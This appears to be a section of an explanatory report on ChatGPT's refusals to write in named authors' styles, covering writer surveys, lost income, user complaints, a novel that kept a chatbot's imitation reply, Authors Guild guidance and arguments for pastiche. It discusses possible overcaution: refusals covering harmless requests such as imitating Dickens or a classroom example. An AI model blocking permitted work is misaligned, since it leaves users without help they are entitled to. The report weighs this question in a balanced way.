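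Nobody appears to have published such a test of ChatGPT. The closest equivalent is an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.2 models by Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They consider word overlap and similar measures poorly suited to judging style, so they had another language model score how closely Llama's texts resembled historical Dutch literature in translation. Fine-tuning on the books raised the scores. "Unlearning", training meant to remove what a model has learned, then lowered them substantially but did not remove the style completely. The texts somewhat resembled the literature even before fine-tuning, which is another reason to include plain stories in a test of ChatGPT.

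The older texts would be the hardest to obtain. OpenAI has replaced the models that ChatGPT used before July, so a researcher would depend on stories saved by users or in earlier studies, such as the Washington University team's imitations of Dickens. Developers can still generate new imitations with one version of GPT-4o until January 2027, but these would come through the API, without ChatGPT's own instructions, and might differ from what ChatGPT users received.

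## What writers and users report

Nobody appears to have surveyed writers about ChatGPT's refusals, and the existing surveys cover AI in general. The rest of the evidence comes from individuals, including users who complained in July 2026, a novelist whose book contained a chatbot's reply, and writers who asked a chatbot to imitate them.

### Why one survey found 61 per cent and another 13

In an essay on AI and fiction, Lvovsky cites a survey in which 61 per cent of writers used AI and a "contemporaneous" Authors Guild poll in which only 13 per cent did. Lvovsky attributes the difference to the Guild's more traditionally literary membership. That may explain part of it, but the polls took place about a year and a half apart and asked different questions.

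The higher figure comes from *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025). The ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the analyst Josh Bernoff ran the survey in the summer of 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). Asked "how often do you use AI tools for writing, editing, or research", 61 per cent of 1,190 journalists, marketers, ghostwriters and other professionals answered "sometimes" or more often. That figure excludes the 291 fiction authors who also took part, 42 per cent of whom used AI.

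The lower figure comes from an Authors Guild poll of more than 2,400 authors, 13 per cent of whom used generative AI as part of their writing process. The Guild's announcement is undated, but the poll probably took place around the end of 2023, because the announcement mentions both Bard and Gemini, Google's old and new names for its chatbot, and refers to the spring of 2023 as "last spring".

The Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk could count as an AI user in Gotham's poll and a non-user in the Guild's. Lvovsky recounts that in May 2026 she described asking a model what songs her characters might have danced to, and later had to clarify that she had written the book herself. Looking up songs is research, which Gotham's question includes, but she could honestly have told the Guild that AI was not part of her writing process.

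A third survey covers fiction publishing in the UK. Between February and May 2025, Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett questioned 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and other publishing professionals. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* summarises the answers. A third of the novelists used AI, mostly to find information.

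| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use AI | Report losing work or income to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Spring 2023 | About 1,700 authors | 23% | – |
| Authors Guild | About the end of 2023 | More than 2,400 authors | 13% | 6% (work) |
| University of Cambridge | February to May 2025 | 258 UK novelists | 33% | 39% (income) |
| Gotham Ghostwriters | Summer 2025 | 1,190 writing professionals | 61% | 40% of freelancers and small-agency staff (income) |
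| Gotham Ghostwriters | Summer 2025 | 291 fiction authors | 42% | – |

The two 2025 figures for fiction, 33 and 42 per cent, are fairly close. Random samples of that size would each have a margin of error of about six points, and Gotham's sample wasn't random, because its sponsors passed the survey around their own networks.

Among Gotham's professionals, AI use ranged from 84 per cent of "thought leadership" writers, who produce articles for business leaders, to 44 per cent of journalists and 33 per cent of copy editors. The overall figure of 61 per cent therefore depends heavily on which professions answered. It also depends on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Only 26 per cent used it daily, while including those who answered "rarely" would raise the total to 78 per cent.

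The Authors Guild's own results give reason for caution about any single poll. Its *AI Survey 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*, from spring 2023, found that 23 per cent of authors used generative AI. Within a year the figure had dropped to 13 per cent, although chatbots were becoming more popular. Some authors may have stopped using AI after learning that companies had trained it on their books, but a change in who answered is at least as likely to explain the drop.

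Holloway reports in *News Summary* that Gotham was collecting answers for a second survey around September 2026, when the US Justice Department intervened in the OpenAI litigation. That timing would make it the first large survey of writers since the refusals began.

### Lost income and imitation

About two in five of Gotham's freelancers, and a similar share of the Cambridge novelists, said that AI had reduced their income. Both groups probably lost much of that income from the same kind of work. Collett explains that most novelists can't live on their novels and depend on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which are disappearing. Many of Gotham's freelancers do that kind of work full time. ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Stephen King gives a company that uses it to write brochures no reason to rehire a copywriter.

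The figures also depend on writers knowing why they lost work. A freelancer whose client stops sending work often can't tell whether the client switched to AI or cut the budget. Half of the Guild's respondents said they did not know whether they had lost work to AI. Gotham's results show only reduced, unchanged or increased income, so people who were unsure must have picked one of the three or skipped the question.

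Some support comes from outside the surveys. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes a paper that found books written with AI were flooding the market and diluting sales, though this kind of dilution doesn't depend on imitating any particular author.

The Guild's second poll came closest to asking about style. In it, 78 per cent of authors said they would not license their books for AI training if the company could not prohibit certain prompts, such as requests to mimic the author, or significant use of the books in its output. Some 33 per cent would have refused even with extra pay and control over such uses. If those authors are all among the 78 per cent, control could have mattered to about 45 per cent of respondents, some of whom were undecided.

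ChatGPT now refuses the sort of prompt these authors wanted to prohibit. But they wanted the prohibition as a condition of a paid licence, and the refusals came without a licence or payment.

### Prompts that stopped working

The most widely quoted complaint comes from a Reddit user who said their prompts had been "soooo specific" and had produced "exactly what I wanted", according to The Next Web. In the quoted remarks, the user doesn't say which authors the prompts named or what the texts were for. If the prompts were that specific, the author's name was only one detail, and leaving it out might make little difference to the user.

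Readers of the technology site Slashdot mostly joked about the news or predicted that people would move to models they can run on their own computers. One said AI was useless to him unless it could write his technical documents in the style of Hunter S. Thompson. Another wrote that Claude had refused to imitate an author earlier in the year, "right after it had just written a story" in that author's style. This is one anonymous recollection, but it fits how chatbots' answers vary, and it suggests that ChatGPT was not the first chatbot to refuse.

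These complaints show that some people used the feature and missed it, but not how many. The surveys don't measure this either. Gotham asked about twenty uses of AI, from suggesting titles to checking reading level, but imitating another author was not among them.

One of Gotham's respondents, a ghostwriter who uses AI every day, uploads hours of interviews with clients, partly to "better match my client's natural voice and tone". The client has agreed to this imitation and is paying for it. If the client were a well-known author, ChatGPT might refuse a request that named her, because it can't verify her consent.

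### The chatbot's reply in chapter 3

In May 2025, readers of Lena McDonald's fantasy romance *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found this sentence in the third chapter: "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style". J. Bree is another author in the genre. The sentence reads like a chatbot's answer to a request from McDonald, although it doesn't show which chatbot she used.

Someone had removed the sentence from the book by the time 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* appeared. The reporter bought a copy and couldn't find the sentence, but reviews on Amazon and Goodreads still had screenshots of it. Tangermann's *Readers Annoyed When Fantasy Novel Accidentally Leaves AI Prompt in Published Version* and NDTV's *Author Caught Using AI In Book Blunder* also covered the case. All three reports may depend on the same screenshots, so together they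 are not much stronger evidence than one. Still, nobody seems to have disputed that the sentence was there.

Boing Boing's *Authors leaving AI prompts and responses in their novels* (2025) adds a passage from a book by K.C. Crowne, in which a chatbot offers an "enhanced version" of a scene. The passage is evidence of AI editing but not of imitation. McDonald's book therefore remains the only confirmed case in which the leftover text names another author. Authors who proofread carefully will delete the chatbot's remarks, so nobody can estimate from these cases how many novels contain imitations.

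The chatbot also said it had drawn on Bree for more tension, "gritty undertones" and "raw emotional subtext". These are moods rather than habits of prose, and they closely resemble the "hallmarks" that ChatGPT now offers in place of King's style. If the chatbot had refused, McDonald could have asked for more tension and grit and might have received much the same chapter.

### Writers who read imitations of themselves

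In *Thousands of AI‑written books*, the historian Beers (2026) describes asking Claude for an essay in her own style about an early twentieth-century politician. She "struggled to recognise" herself in the result and wondered whether Claude had read too little of her work. She then asked for an essay in the style of George Orwell, about whom she has written a book. She thought Orwell might well have written one of its phrases and would have liked its image of a slowly boiling frog, but a sentence about a "statistical average" of human minds rang false to her.

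The author Chris Anderson had a similar experience with an earlier model. He told NPR (2024) that its sentences were grammatical but fell well short of his style. He did keep one of its ideas, moving his opening scene from a meeting room to a karaoke bar.

Beers's and Anderson's accounts are a poor guide to what readers would notice, because both writers knew which text was the imitation and knew their own habits better than any reader does. In blind comparisons, readers without literary training were much easier to please. The accounts are more useful for showing what the writers minded. Beers minded that a company might analyse and mimic her voice as well as take her research. Julia Angwin, who sued Grammarly's owner, objected instead to bad advice being given under her name.

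The essay in *AI Writing in My Style on AI Writing in My Style*, published by Writing About Our Generation, is even harder to use as testimony, because the title suggests that a chatbot wrote it. Its narrator says, "I write because I have lived through these changes in communication", and contrasts this with a machine that writes because somebody asked it to. If a chatbot did write the essay, it imitated the writer's claim to experience as well as the writer's style.

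### The Authors Guild's guidance

The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* advises against having AI imitate another writer's "unique styles, voices, or other distinctive attributes", but only when this is done "in ways that harm the works". The Next Web quotes the advice without this condition, which makes the rule sound absolute. It would be hard to argue that a parody written for a friend's birthday harms the original works, but a cheap series of thrillers in Stephen King's style, sold to his readers, might well do so.

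The Next Web may have been quoting a newer version. Human2AI's *Publishers Weekly* (2026) dates an update of the guidance to 12 May 2026, and the Authors Guild may have dropped the condition then. Its own announcement describes the update as a guide to legal risks and to which uses of AI raise more concern than others, and doesn't mention a change to the rule on mimicry.

In its annual report, the Authors Guild (2026) says it does not oppose writers' use of AI as a tool, though it strongly encourages them to write the words themselves. It also thinks authors who fine-tune a model on their own books, to write more in their own style, raise fewer ethical concerns than those who draw on other people's work. The Guild says these authors should still tell their readers.

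ChatGPT is stricter than the Guild on the condition about harm. It refused requests from Engadget and Ars Technica without information about whether anyone would publish the result, and it refused to imitate Charles Dickens, whose works a pastiche can hardly harm. OpenAI could reply that the Guild is advising writers, who know what they intend to do with a text, whereas a chatbot has to accept or refuse a request before anyone has used the text.

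### The case for pastiche

Writers imitated one another long before chatbots. Marcel Proust retold the story of a diamond fraud in the styles of Balzac, Flaubert and others, and Max Beerbohm published Christmas stories in the manner of Henry James and Rudyard Kipling while both were alive. A good pastiche is also a form of criticism, because it shows more quickly than an essay could what makes an author recognisable. But a pastiche has to match the author's style closely to work, so a parody of Hemingway that keeps only "broad qualities" fails.

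Pastiche is useful for teaching too. A teacher can have ChatGPT describe the same quarrel in the styles of Hemingway, Toni Morrison and Raymond Carver, and ask the class what changed. Published extracts work less well because they are about different things, and students will notice the subject before the style.

Benjamin Franklin taught himself to write by a method that looks much like the one researchers now use on language models. He made short notes on essays in *The Spectator*, put them aside for a few days, rewrote the essays from the notes and compared the results with the originals. His example also weakens part of the case for pastiche, because he learned by doing the rewriting himself, and ChatGPT's refusal doesn't stop anyone from doing that. This point has less force for a teacher who wants examples to discuss, and it doesn't help a reader who only wants a joke.

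A more serious objection concerns consent and scale. In the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher argues that authors may have no meaningful control over whether companies use their books to build systems that can imitate them, and that "imitation can scale". A parody took Beerbohm days and depended on his talent, while a chatbot can produce thousands of imitations a day for people with no talent for it.

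Scale is a good reason to worry about imitations that people sell, but a weak reason to refuse a page that a teacher will read out once. A limit on length would suit the worry better than a complete refusal, because a parody or classroom example rarely needs more than a page or two, while a novel that competes with Stephen King's needs hundreds. Users could get around the limit by asking for one page at a time, but they would have to do much of the work themselves, and the refusals are no harder to get around. OpenAI may still prefer to refuse, because a limit on length would do little to reduce its legal risk if a court counted short imitations against it.

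None of the July tests included a request for an open parody, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT would write one. One Slashdot reader wondered how it would respond to a request to write like "Bad Hemingway", a reference to a contest for deliberately terrible imitations.

### Which authors the refusals protect

Another Slashdot reader asked whether everyone else, "including 'up-and-coming' writers, can be copied". The only published evidence on authors little known outside their own country comes from SAYS, which reported that ChatGPT refused to imitate one Malaysian writer and appeared to imitate three others. No outlet seems to have asked ChatGPT to imitate a debut novelist, a self-published author or anyone who writes mainly romance.

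A test would matter most for romance. Two-thirds of all respondents to the Cambridge survey thought AI "extremely threatened" romance authors, more than said the same of thriller or crime writers. J. Bree, the only author a chatbot is known to have named in a published imitation, also writes romance.

If ChatGPT's refusals cover only famous authors, they protect the writers who, by Judge Chhabria's reasoning, need protection least. Extending the refusals to all authors might not help lesser-known writers much. Lvovsky argues that AI automates the formulas of commercial fiction, which many working writers rely on for a living, and ChatGPT will still write a formulaic romance on request.

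A little-known author has some protection if a model has too little information about her work to imitate it, as Beers suspected of Claude. A user can make up for this by pasting in a few of her chapters, but none of the published tests of ChatGPT included this.
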